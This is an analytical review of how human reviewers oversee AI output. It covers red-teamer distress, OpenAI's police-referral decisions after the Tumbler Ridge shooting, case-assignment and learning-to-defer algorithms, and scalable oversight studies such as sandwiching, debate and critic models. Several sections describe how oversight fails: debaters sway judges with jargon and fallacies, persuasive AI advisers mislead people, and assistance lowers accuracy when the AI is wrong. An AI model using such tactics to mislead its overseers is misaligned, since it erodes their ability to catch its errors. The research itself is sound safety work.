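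Pendse and colleagues base this argument on comparisons with actors, therapists, war photographers and moderators, and collected no new data on red-teamers. Many of their suggestions, such as discussing a role with colleagues afterwards to separate it from oneself, come from those professions. They also recommend giving each person a variety of projects. That would keep a company's best red-teamer from spending every week on the most disturbing topic, and would make it harder for anyone to avoid such topics completely.

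In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) directly measured the distress that red-teaming can cause. They asked 20 students and graduates of regional South Korean universities, a group many Koreans regard as inferior, to spend 45 minutes drawing out a chatbot's prejudice against people like them. Participants' distress rose sharply, with an average increase slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes. Their opinion of how others saw their group fell, but their personal self-esteem did not change significantly. Five participants had reactions worrying enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support.

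Yet 14 of the 20 participants said the session was too short, and many felt they were protecting other people. Distress does not always make people avoid the work, at least over 45 minutes. Participants' negative feelings increased more if they found the task frustrating, but Kim and colleagues report no similar link with the number of successful attacks. The study therefore doesn't support the idea that success itself causes the distress, though a sample of 20 could easily miss a moderate effect.

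The study had no comparison group doing a neutral task. The researchers also excluded volunteers with certain symptoms of trauma, so other people might react more strongly. But Ganguli and colleagues found very little distress among their reviewers, who rated how upset they felt at 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. Only 15 people answered that survey, and all of them could skip conversations. People who red-team as a full-time job may feel different after a year, and *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that there is little research on their well-being.

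It is therefore plausible that skilled red-teamers avoid some topics, and theory gives more reason to expect this in red-teaming than in most other review work, but nobody has shown that it happens. Letting people decline topics is a sensible protection, as long as the company finds a willing specialist and records the refusals, as it should also record skipped items.

### Deciding whether to call the police

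People who review flagged conversations may have to decide whether to report a user to the police. OpenAI has explained in some detail how it makes these decisions, largely because of the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Comparable accounts from other AI companies are hard to find.

Two weeks after the attack, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, wrote to Canada's minister for AI about the account the company had banned in June 2025. According to O'Leary (2026), human reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether the account should be referred to the police. OpenAI found no "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

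Other sources confirm the main points. In *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026), a Royal Canadian Mounted Police spokesman says OpenAI contacted investigators after the shooting. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026) and The Decoder describe the staff debate that The Wall Street Journal uncovered.

The case went up to the company's leaders, so there is no sign of avoidance, but those leaders were not necessarily skilled at predicting violence. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with mental health, behavioral and law enforcement experts "several months ago", and that mental health and behavioral experts "now" help assess difficult cases. She did not say that any of them had seen this account in 2025. People who knew the company's rules well may have made a judgment that required knowledge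 of violent behavior.

Better reviewers might not have changed the outcome, because OpenAI's criteria for referring an account to the police were strict. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account under its new, more flexible criteria. If so, an expert who faithfully applied the old criteria might also have decided against a referral. Outsiders cannot check this without seeing the conversations, and OpenAI has a strong incentive to say that it has fixed the problem.

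Even the wording of the old threshold is uncertain. It is "credible and imminent" in O'Leary's letter but "credible or imminent" in an OpenAI statement quoted by The Standard. A reviewer applying the rule would need to know which is right, because a believable plan for next year would qualify only under "or".

### The cost of reporting too many users

OpenAI also had reasons not to report everyone who worried it. According to SeekYourSounds, the company believes that an unannounced police visit can be distressing and that reporting too readily raises privacy concerns. Privacy expert Sharon Bauer told the outlet that Canadian practice allows disclosure without consent when there is an imminent risk of serious bodily harm, but that the right balance is hard to find.

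Real attackers are rare, which makes this balance harder. Suppose that 10 of every 100,000 flagged users are planning an attack, and that reviewers refer 9 of them to the police, along with 1% of the harmless users. The police would receive about 1,009 referrals, and fewer than 1 in 100 would involve a real attacker. If specialists referred the same 9 attackers but only 0.1% of the harmless users, the police would receive about 109 referrals, and 1 in 12 would involve a real attacker. These rates are invented, and nobody has shown that specialists can achieve them. But the example suggests that much of an expert's value may come from recognizing harmless conversations, which leaves the police more time for the dangerous ones.

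Some of the necessary information may also be missing from the chat log. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had based its decision on "what we could see at that time". SeekYourSounds mentions other alarming online activity by the attacker, including on the gaming platform Roblox. Police might be able to combine evidence from several companies, which no reviewer at one company could do. This is a reason to refer a doubtful case to them even when the chat log alone would not justify it.

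### Changes since the shooting

In her letter, O'Leary promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and regular reviews of the thresholds at which OpenAI's software flags possible violence. The company has not said how often the new experts disagree with the original reviewers, which would help show whether the experts are improving decisions.

Involving experts is a move toward specialist handling, but it would not have helped OpenAI detect the attacker's second ChatGPT account, which the company discovered only after the police named her. A system meant to detect banned users who come back had missed it. OpenAI gave the account to the police and promised to improve the system. It has not said whether anyone reviewed that account's conversations before the attack. If nobody did, the most important conversations may never have reached a reviewer, in which case no reviewer could have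 avoided them.

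## Algorithms that match cases to reviewers

Software can assign each case to a reviewer, so experts don't pick cases from a queue. Given how likely each reviewer is to misjudge each case and how much harm a mistake would do, it can calculate the assignment with the lowest expected loss. This calculation is fairly well understood, but accurate inputs are much harder to get, especially when the only records come from reviewers who chose their own cases.

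### The assignment problem

Let sᵢ be the stakes of case i, let eᵢᵣ be the chance that reviewer r gets it wrong, and let xᵢᵣ be 1 if that reviewer takes the case and 0 otherwise. The problem is to choose the assignment that minimizes

Σᵢ Σᵣ xᵢᵣ × sᵢ × eᵢᵣ,

where every case goes to exactly one reviewer and no reviewer gets more cases than they have capacity for.

With one expert and one novice, the solution is simple. Moving a case from the novice to the expert saves

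stakes × (novice's error rate − expert's error rate).

The expert should take the cases with the largest savings. If the novice still had a case with a larger saving than one of the expert's, swapping the two would reduce the loss. In the 100-case example, moving a hard case to the expert saves 5 and moving a routine one saves 0.02, so the expert should take the hard cases first.

If some cases take longer than others, the company should rank them by the saving per minute of the expert's time. Giving the expert a hard case that takes ten minutes saves 0.5 per minute, while giving the expert a routine case that takes one minute saves 0.02. A hard case would have to take 250 times as long as a routine one before the expert should leave it to the novice.

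In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) prove a version of this rule for any number of reviewers, human or AI. Each case goes to the reviewer whose chance of being right is highest after subtracting a "shadow price" for that reviewer's time. The shadow price is the value of one more place in the reviewer's schedule. In the 100-case example, an expert with room for 50 cases has a shadow price of 0.02, because an extra place would go to another routine case. If the expert had room for only eight, the novice would get two of the hard cases, and an extra place would be worth 5. A company could use this figure to decide whether to hire another expert.

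Wu and colleagues count only accuracy, but the stakes of a case can change who should review it. Suppose an expert is 10 percentage points more accurate than a novice on spam, where a mistake does 1 unit of harm, and 3 points more accurate on threats, where a mistake does 20. An algorithm that maximizes accuracy would assign the expert to spam, while one that minimizes harm would assign the expert to threats, because the expert prevents an average of 0.6 units of harm per threat and 0.1 per spam case.

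A reviewer who is weaker overall can still be the best one for a particular case. Wu and colleagues compared two language models on multiple-choice questions. One was right 47% of the time and the other 32%, but the weaker model did better on college chemistry. In their tests on images, text and tables, matching cases to reviewers' strengths beat random assignment however they divided the workload. One test paired a neural network with a human annotator, whose accuracy they measured by checking recorded answers against known labels.

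### Learning to defer

Some models hand a case to a person whenever they are unsure, an approach called rejection learning. It takes no account of whether the person would do any better. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed learning to defer, in which the model hands over a case only if

person's expected loss + cost of asking < model's expected loss.

Their example is a model that screens for melanoma and does badly on tumors without pigment. Rejection learning would send those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting such tumors, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

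The two approaches can disagree in both directions. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of error on one case and a 10% chance on another, while the doctor's chances are 40% and 2%. A model that defers whenever its chance of error exceeds 20% will hand over the first case and keep the second. If consulting the doctor has no downside and all mistakes are equally harmful, it should do the opposite. Madras and colleagues proved that the approaches coincide if the person's expected loss is the same on every case, but this condition is unlikely to hold when some cases are much harder than others.

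Data on real decisions were difficult to obtain, so Madras and colleagues simulated three human decision-makers, one highly accurate, one biased and one inconsistent. Learning to defer made the combined system more accurate or fairer, but the results depend on how closely real reviewers resemble the simulated ones.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the method a firmer mathematical basis. They train two programs from samples of an expert's decisions: a classifier that answers, and a "rejector" that decides whether to defer. When all errors count equally, the ideal rule is to defer if

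chance that the expert is right > chance that the classifier's best answer is right.

The training method is consistent, meaning it approaches the ideal rule as the amount of training data grows. One test used a simulated expert who recognized some of ten kinds of image perfectly and guessed at the others, though a human reviewer's strengths are rarely so easy to identify.

Training the two programs together can also make the classifier good at the cases it keeps but poor at those it hands over. This is a problem in practice when the experts are away or have quit, because the classifier must then decide those cases itself.

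### Several experts with limited time

Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2022) extended the method to a team of experts in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*. The software estimates how likely the classifier and each expert are to be right about a case, then assigns the case to whichever is most likely to be right. Verma and colleagues tested this on classifying galaxies, skin lesions and hate speech.

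An expert who is better than everyone else at everything would then get every case. One remedy is to add a fixed penalty for using an expert, as *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) does. It defines the total penalty for deferring as α × (1 if the expert is wrong, 0 if right) + β, where β is the fixed penalty. But β is set during training, so it stays the same even when half the team is on vacation.

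Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, impose the limits when the cases arrive. Their system divides the cases into batches, such as a day's work, and knows how many each expert can take. It then chooses the assignment for the whole batch that maximizes

Σ estimated chance that the chosen reviewer is right,

where each case gets one reviewer and each reviewer stays within their limit. To account for stakes, the system gives costlier errors more weight when it learns the estimates.

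Assigning cases in batches can lead to fewer mistakes than filling the best expert's schedule first. Suppose an expert has time for only one of two cases and has a 90% chance of being right about either, while a novice has an 85% chance on the first and 60% on the second. If the expert takes the first case when it arrives, the two reviewers will make 0.5 mistakes on average. If the software waits for both cases and gives the expert the second, they will make 0.25. Wu and colleagues found modest but consistent gains in one test when they assigned cases 100 at a time. Waiting may be too dangerous when a conversation is about an imminent attack, so a company should exempt urgent cases from batching.

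Alves and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested their system on suspicious bank account applications. In the main version, missing a fraud cost about 17.5 times as much as rejecting an honest customer. The nine fraud analysts were synthetic, with error rates set by a formula. The system reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average. In one of the six settings, however, it did no better than random assignment, and its predictions of which analysts would be right were worse than chance.

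### Dividing labels between people and AI

Companies also have to decide whether a person or an AI system should supply each preference label, a judgment about which of two chatbot answers is better. The same reasoning applies. A person should label a pair of answers if

value of a correct label × (AI's error rate − person's error rate) > extra cost of the person.

If a correct label is worth $5, an AI label costs 1 cent and a human label costs $1, the person must be about 20 percentage points more accurate than the AI to be worth the extra cost. A person may be that much more accurate on a question about medication but not on one about grammar. When the better answer depends on values, an "error" can only mean disagreeing with the people whose preferences the company wants the model to follow. The value of a label is also hard to calculate, because a model learns less from the tenth label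 on the same kind of question than from the first. A fair test of a system that assigns questions to reviewers would train models on the labels it collects and compare those models.

Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study a related problem. A company has AI predictions for many tasks, such as estimating the average answer to each question in a survey, and can afford a limited number of human labels to correct them. Let A be the variation in people's answers that the AI predictions cannot explain. With n human labels, the expected squared error on a task is roughly A/n. To minimize the total error, the number of labels for each task should be proportional to

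√(importance × A ÷ cost per label).

The formula uses a square root because each extra label on the same task helps less than the one before. In the survey that Ye and colleagues used, A ranged from 0.024 to 0.239. The hardest question should therefore get about 3.2 times as many labels as the easiest, if the two questions are equally important and cost the same to label.

Nobody knows A in advance, so the system estimates it from the labels as they arrive and uses the estimate to allocate the next ones. In synthetic tests, it needed up to 22.7% fewer labels than an equal split to reach the same accuracy. In the survey, which had 68 questions and more than 2,000 respondents, it needed up to 4.5% fewer. The gains were larger in cases that Ye and colleagues constructed so that importance, cost and difficulty all varied, with errors up to 40% lower than under an equal split. A company reviewing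 both spam and threats of violence would probably resemble those cases more than the survey.

Ye and colleagues treat human answers as the truth plus random noise that averages out as more people answer. This makes sense for a survey, where the goal is to find out what people think. It works less well when reviewers share a misconception, because averaging cannot remove it. The method treats labelers as interchangeable, so it can determine how many people should review a task but not whether they should be experts.

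### Two studies of which cases reach people

A router is software that decides where to send each case. In *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), Lyu, Zhang and colleagues describe one at the online furniture retailer Wayfair. It helps decide whether a photo can be a product's main image. The photo must meet 11 rules, such as having no added text and showing enough of the product's front.

The router chooses between a cheap AI model, the same model with extra time to reason, and a person. It estimates each version's chance of being right and the chance that both will be wrong. A photo goes to a person if both versions are likely to fail or if neither is likely enough to succeed. In a test on 1,405 photos, the results were as follows:

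| Where the router sent the photo | Share of photos | Accuracy of cheap version | Accuracy of reasoning version | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap version | 40.6% | 76.7% | 78.6% | 12.8% |
| Reasoning version | 37.7% | 75.1% | 79.6% | 12.5% |
| Person | 21.7% | 39.7% | 33.8% | 50.8% |

The router clearly found photos that were difficult for the AI, and extra reasoning did not help with them. But of the roughly 294 photos that both versions got wrong, only about 155 reached a person, and the other 139 or so went through automatically. The AI was a small model that newer ones have surpassed, so the error rates are probably out of date, but a better model would not necessarily catch a larger share of its mistakes.

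Lyu and colleagues report that the whole system was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the reasoning version alone. They calculated the 82.8% by counting every human decision as correct. If the reviewers erred on 15% of the photos they received, the system's accuracy would be 79.5%, and if they erred on 40%, it would be about 74%. Human review would still be worthwhile, since the AI was wrong about most of these photos, but the benefit would be much smaller.

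The assumption that reviewers are perfect is least plausible for the photos that reach them. Both versions often failed on subjective rules, such as whether the product is the main focus of the picture, where they were both wrong 17.4% of the time. They never both failed on an objective rule, such as whether a person appears. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that people can disagree about the subjective rules too. Clearer instructions might help more with these photos than better reviewers would. Wayfair could use the router's records to find which rules to rewrite.

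A router's settings can matter as much as its design. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics. She compared eight setups, which differed in details such as whether the model gave its reasoning first. Their accuracy was similar, between 68.2% and 70.3%. In all eight, she then flagged an answer for human review if the model's score for it was below 0.99.

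The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of the answers, depending on the setup. In the default setup, it flagged 36.0%, and the remaining answers were right 83.6% of the time. This implies that only about 45% of the flagged answers were right, so the rule was useful there. When the model reasoned step by step first, the rule flagged 0.9% of answers and left accuracy almost unchanged. One likely reason is that the software may have read the score before the model gave its final answer. An organization could easily make the same mistake and wrongly believe that people were checking its doubtful cases.

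Sending a case to a person when several setups disagree would not solve the problem, because all eight gave the same answer to 191 questions, about 16% of the total, and that answer differed from the human one. Yorke measured correctness against topic labels that people had assigned for earlier research, and some of those labels are debatable. For example, the human coders put a question about a women's refuge in financial trouble under law and crime, while three of the setups put it under social welfare. No reviewers took part in the study, so it doesn't show how accurately people would have judged the flagged answers.

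Yorke also examined 37 British and European Union policy documents, which generally call for human oversight where the stakes are high but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to the organizations involved. An organization could comply with a requirement to review uncertain answers and still show its reviewers fewer than one answer in a hundred.

### Estimating skill from past work

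An assignment algorithm needs each reviewer's error rate on each kind of case. Past decisions are the obvious source for these rates, but they can be badly misleading if reviewers chose their own cases.

Suppose the hard cases in the 100-case example are of two kinds that the software cannot tell apart. On the clearer half, the expert errs 5% of the time and the novice 20%. On the murkier half, they err 25% and 60% of the time. Their average error rates are still 15% and 40%, but the records depend on who took what:

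| How reviewers got the hard cases | Expert's recorded error rate | Novice's recorded error rate | Expert's apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 15% | 40% | 25 points |
| Expert took the clearer ones | 5% | 60% | 55 points |
| Expert took the murkier ones | 25% | 20% | −5 points |

If the expert has been avoiding murky cases, the algorithm will overestimate the expert's advantage and send hard cases to the expert. That is the right decision, though the results will be worse than the company expects. The situation in the last row is more dangerous. If novices have sensibly been passing the murkiest cases to the expert, the expert will look worse than the novice, and the algorithm will start sending hard cases to the novice. Novices would then review the hard cases, as the avoidance hypothesis predicts, even though the expert never avoided them.

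Alves and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the past cases to their synthetic analysts at random. For real teams, they suggest occasionally giving each expert randomly selected cases and evaluating the experts on those cases, so that nobody scores lower for getting the hardest work.

If the expert and the novice were each randomly assigned 50 hard cases, the 25-point gap between them would be about three times its standard error, which is enough to be fairly sure the gap is real. But each hard case that goes to the novice instead of the expert adds 5 to the expected loss, so the experiment would add about 250. Testing both reviewers on old cases with known answers could measure the gap without this loss, as long as the old cases resemble the new ones.

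Wu and colleagues' method assumes that the system learns the right answer soon after each decision, but such answers may be scarce. A bank usually finds out about a fraud eventually, whereas a wrongly dismissed conversation may never come to light. The algorithm would therefore learn mostly from cases that ended badly or that somebody appealed.

Algorithms can also use reviewers' credentials. *MERIT* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) matches scientific papers with reviewers using the reviewers' own publications. It first lists the expertise a paper needs and separates what is essential to the paper's main contribution from what merely helps. For example, if a paper tests a new algorithm on a standard benchmark, a benchmark specialist works on a related topic but may be unable to judge the algorithm. In tests, the system correctly classified reviewers as suitable or unsuitable 71.6% of the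 time, slightly better than much larger general-purpose models. Of the reviewers it classified as suitable, 62% were actually suitable.

A similar system could use publications instead of biased work records to find a virologist for a conversation about viruses. But publications show what someone has studied, not how often they are right about flagged conversations, and many good moderators have never published anything.

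### Stakes, refusals and fatigue

A model's confidence is a poor guide to how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of being wrong about a possible threat, a mistake would do 1,000 units of harm, and a reviewer would halve the chance of error. Sending the case to the reviewer prevents 5 units of expected harm. Now suppose the model has a 40% chance of being wrong about a spam message, a mistake would do 1 unit of harm, and the reviewer would be wrong 10% of the time. Sending that case prevents 0.3 units. A router that uses only the model's confidence would send the spam message to the reviewer instead of the possible threat.

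Neither the Wayfair router nor Yorke's rule takes stakes into account. Ye and colleagues' formula includes importance, but someone has to supply the importance values. Estimating the stakes of a conversation before anyone has read it requires another classifier, which may also make mistakes. A rough scale with a few levels would still be better than treating every error as equally serious.

Assignment algorithms also tend to treat reviewers as machines with a fixed capacity. Wu and colleagues mention fatigue as a reason to limit an expert's workload, but the expert's accuracy in their model does not fall during the day. They leave the question of how people react to their assigned cases to future research. Alves and colleagues' system can handle an absent analyst, but not one who turns down particular cases.

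If the expert in the 100-case example declined three of the ten hard cases and the novice took them, the expected loss would rise from 32.8 to 47.8. The algorithm would still predict 32.8 unless the company recorded the refusals and used them in the next calculation.

Fatigue may matter less to the choice of reviewer. If a full day of hard cases raised the expert's error rate on them from 15% to 25%, assigning each one to the expert rather than the novice would still save 3, far more than for a routine case. The greater danger is that the expert gets sick of the work and quits. An algorithm that considers only today's cases doesn't account for this risk, so the company should limit how many distressing or contentious cases anyone gets, even if that reduces accuracy somewhat.

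When an algorithm learns from reviewers' errors, reviewers can avoid hard cases by doing badly on them, deliberately or through lack of effort, because the algorithm will then assign them fewer. None of these studies tested whether people do this. Assignment by algorithm prevents the simplest kind of avoidance, skipping cases in a queue, but only if the algorithm can recognize hard cases and the reviewers cooperate. The algorithm in Peru's environmental agency, which lacked the managers' knowledge of their staff, moved complex cases away from experienced analysts.

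### Paying more for harder work

A company can also make hard cases more attractive. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that did this while producing detailed descriptions of about 4,000 videos. An AI model drafted each description, a trained captioner wrote a critique that the model used to revise it, and a reviewer checked the result. More than 600 people applied, about 20 became captioners, and around eight of the best captioners became reviewers.

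Reviewers earned more when the work they checked was worse. A set contained ten videos, and the pay depended on the captioner's accuracy:

| Captioner's accuracy | Reviewer's pay per set |
|---|---|
| At least 90% on all tasks | $15 |
| At least 70% | $20 |
| Below 70% | $25 |
| 50% or less | $30 |
| 30% or less | $35 |

This has an important advantage over most of the algorithms because it doesn't require predicting difficulty. The project set the pay after the review, when the number of errors was known. A reviewer who got a bad set had less reason to resent it or rush through it. But the worst sets paid 2.3 times as much as the best, so a reviewer earned less per hour on them if those sets took more than 2.3 times as long.

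The weakness is that reviewers could earn more by reporting errors that weren't there. Captioners could appeal, and managers checked a random sample of reviews. Reviewers whose work had major problems had to redo the batch, and three such incidents led to suspension. These checks work only if managers can tell who is right, which is easier when the question is whether a caption describes a video correctly than when it is whether someone is planning violence.

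Captioners had the opposite incentive. They earned $30 a set, with a $5 bonus for high accuracy and deductions of up to $15 for low accuracy, and Cen and colleagues mention no adjustment for difficult videos. However, each set included all five kinds of description for every video, so captioners could not write only the camera work descriptions, which took about two minutes each, and skip the spatial relationship descriptions, which took about five.

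The second round of checking seems to have helped. A model trained on the critiques after review picked the better of two descriptions 89.8% of the time, compared with 73.1% for one trained on the critiques before review. But Cen and colleagues did not compare the sliding scale with flat pay, so the improvement may have come from having a second person check the work rather than from how people were paid.

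A company that reviews flagged conversations can use the assignment problem to estimate how large a bonus to pay experts for hard cases. If giving a case to an expert instead of a novice prevents a loss of 5, the company gains from paying any bonus below 5. The bonus should depend on the case's difficulty, not the reviewer's verdict, because a reviewer who earns more for finding threats will report too many. A second reviewer who doesn't know the first one's verdict could rate the difficulty.

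## AI assistance for reviewers who lack the needed expertise

Assigning cases well only makes the best use of the reviewers a company already has. If every available reviewer gets 40% of a certain kind of case wrong, changing who reviews those cases won't reduce errors. This can happen when nobody on duty knows any cardiology, and it may become common as AI systems produce more work that few people can check. Scalable oversight is meant to lower reviewers' error rates, usually by giving them an AI assistant.

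A reviewer without expertise may not notice when the assistant is wrong. So far, assistance has mostly helped people with cases that the AI would have got right on its own.

### Sandwiching

Testing an assistant requires knowing the right answers, which is awkward if the aim is to help with cases that nobody can judge. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, which uses tasks where a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the idea into a procedure:

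1. Researchers choose a task that experts can do and non-experts cannot do reliably. The model has most of the necessary knowledge but doesn't use it dependably.
2. Non-experts try to get good results from the model with some oversight technique. They may not consult experts or anything experts have written.
3. They stop when they are convinced that the model is performing well.
4. Experts check whether they are right, and compare the results with what the model achieves under expert supervision.
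5. The researchers improve the technique and repeat the process, until non-experts can succeed on the first attempt.

In sandwiching, the non-experts are in the position everyone would be in if AI surpassed the best human experts, but experts can still catch their mistakes. Sandwiching also measures how close an assisted novice comes to an expert, which a company needs to know when it allocates cases. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses the gap between novice and expert to measure success when people without technical expertise tell a model what software they want.

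Many studies score participants against known answers instead of comparing them with experts. This is cheaper, but it doesn't show how well experts would have done on the same cases, with or without AI help.

### Early results with chat, debate and critiques

Bowman and colleagues gave participants difficult exam questions, or questions about a long story they had only five minutes to read. Participants who could chat with an AI assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The results for each task come from only four people. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group for scoring too well without help (84% and 89%), so the results don't show whether assistance helps people who are already good at the task.

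In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data and found a less encouraging explanation for the exam results. Participants who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have done well overall by answering the questions they knew and accepting the assistant's answers to the rest. That strategy works only while people can answer some questions that the model gets wrong.

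Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides who is right. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested the method with questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Judges chose between two answers, and software confirmed which of the debaters' quotations were genuine.

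Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the answers. In consultancy, where a single AI system argued for an answer that was wrong half the time, judges were right 78% of the time. Judges who saw a debate did almost as well as people who had read the stories, who scored about 89% in earlier research. However, these judges lacked information rather than skill. A genuine quotation can establish what happened in a story, but it may not help a reviewer who cannot follow the cardiology.

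In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained models to point out faults in code written by AI. The critics found more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but also reported some that didn't exist. Contractors working with a critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false alarms, so their main contribution was to reject bad criticism.

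The models in these three studies are now obsolete. Today's assistants are right more often, which makes it harder for a person to improve on their answers, and their remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot.

### Google DeepMind's amplified oversight

Google DeepMind calls its version of scalable oversight "amplified oversight". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out the company's safety plans, describes giving raters an AI assistant and combining separate ratings from people and AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, which raters checked for factual accuracy.

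An AI rater with a search engine rated 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while individual human raters averaged 75.1%. The AI deferred to people on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of unaided raters. The combined system reached 89.3%, better than either people or AI alone.

The researchers next tried nine kinds of assistance on these difficult sentences. Only one clearly raised accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3% for individual raters. It showed them search results and selected quotations but not the AI's reasoning or verdict. Versions that showed both reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but when the AI was wrong, they made raters less accurate than having no assistance. Showing the case for each verdict side by side, a simple form of debate, did not mislead raters, but it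 did not help them either.

Raters who saw the quotations were right about 84.5% of the difficult sentences by majority vote, and the combined system reached 91.3%. Practice may explain some of this gain, because raters from the earlier rounds could take part again. The researchers also chose the confidence cutoff on the same sentences they used to test it, so the combined figures are probably a little too high.

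### When the assistant is right and when it is wrong

Two projects in 2026 tried assistance on a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used as its hard cases 122 questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, had low confidence. Non-experts answered 28.4% of them correctly without help and 38.3% when they saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations, but the model alone answered 37.7% correctly.

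For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including possibly unsafe plans by AI agents and conversations in which an AI system might be lying. Groups of three unaided people were right 62.5% of the time, and Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of the items, the people were right and the model was wrong, so people could in principle have corrected many of the model's mistakes.

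Showing people three possible answers from the model barely changed their overall accuracy, but it changed which items they got right. On items the model got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, so the share of all items on which they could correct the model fell from 12.7% to about 7%. They also missed 19% of the unsafe plans with assistance, compared with 10% without it. These comparisons were not randomized, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the change.

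The following table shows how each kind of assistance changed people's accuracy, in percentage points. The first two rows cover only cases where the AI had low confidence.

| Study | What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Search results and quotations | +8.0 | +2.5 (not significant) |
| Xu and colleagues | Two likeliest answers | +17.4 | +5.3 (not significant) |
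| Shi and colleagues | Three possible answers | +7.3 | −16.1 |
| Shi and colleagues | The task split into parts, mostly with suggested answers | +11.5 | −14.4 |

Assistance helps with hard cases, but mainly the ones the AI can solve. The right-hand column matters more for a company that already uses AI to decide cases, because a person can improve accuracy only by correcting the AI's mistakes.

Splitting a task into parts can also omit the main question. When Xu and colleagues had a model split tasks, accuracy rose on reading comprehension but not on detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening, the model produced smaller questions about gardening and none about whether the AI system in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. An assistant that split up the review of a flagged ChatGPT conversation might similarly check the plot of a story and miss the threat in it.

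### Persuasive but wrong arguments

A single AI adviser arguing for the wrong answer can be very persuasive. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. In 140 sessions, the person began with the right answer and one AI adviser argued for the wrong one. In half of those sessions, the person ended up wrong. An adviser that is wrong less often would mislead people less often overall, but people might trust it more.

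Debate gave people some protection against being talked out of a right answer. Only about 12% to 20% of those who started with one abandoned it after a debate, depending on how confident they had been. Overall accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser.

Recchia and colleagues also found that showing people arguments for both answers improved accuracy on questions the AI got wrong, though it made no clear difference overall. Their 192 participants answered questions on law, medicine and an invented language, and knew that the AI was right most of the time. With its help they were right 71% of the time, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting its answer.

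*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people judged claims about unfamiliar technologies. About half of the participants began with a mistaken view of the subject. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. But there were only two possible answers, so people still did little better than guessing after a debate. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%, but letting people discuss the case with each other added nothing.

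A debater can also win by exploiting the judge's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read a debate about who was guilty in a detective story. The researchers had rewritten one side of most debates to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or a misleading first impression. The rewrites moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward that side, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulated side.

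Speaking order also affected the verdicts. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. A company could deal with this fairly easily by varying the order of the two sides between reviewers.

### Experts and contentious cases

None of these studies directly compares how much assistance helps novices and experts. The best clue comes from a later round of Jain and colleagues' experiments, when the raters had more practice and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer clearly helped them with the difficult sentences, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Assistance therefore probably helps novices more than experts, but these raters were practiced crowdworkers, not experts such as cardiologists. An expert might be better at ignoring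 bad advice, or might use good advice in ways a novice could not.

There is even less evidence about contentious cases. Most of the questions were difficult but had a known answer, and scientific papers could settle even the contentious COVID-19 claims. Debate's advantage over a single adviser was 15.2 percentage points among people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and a statistically insignificant 4.7 points among skeptics.

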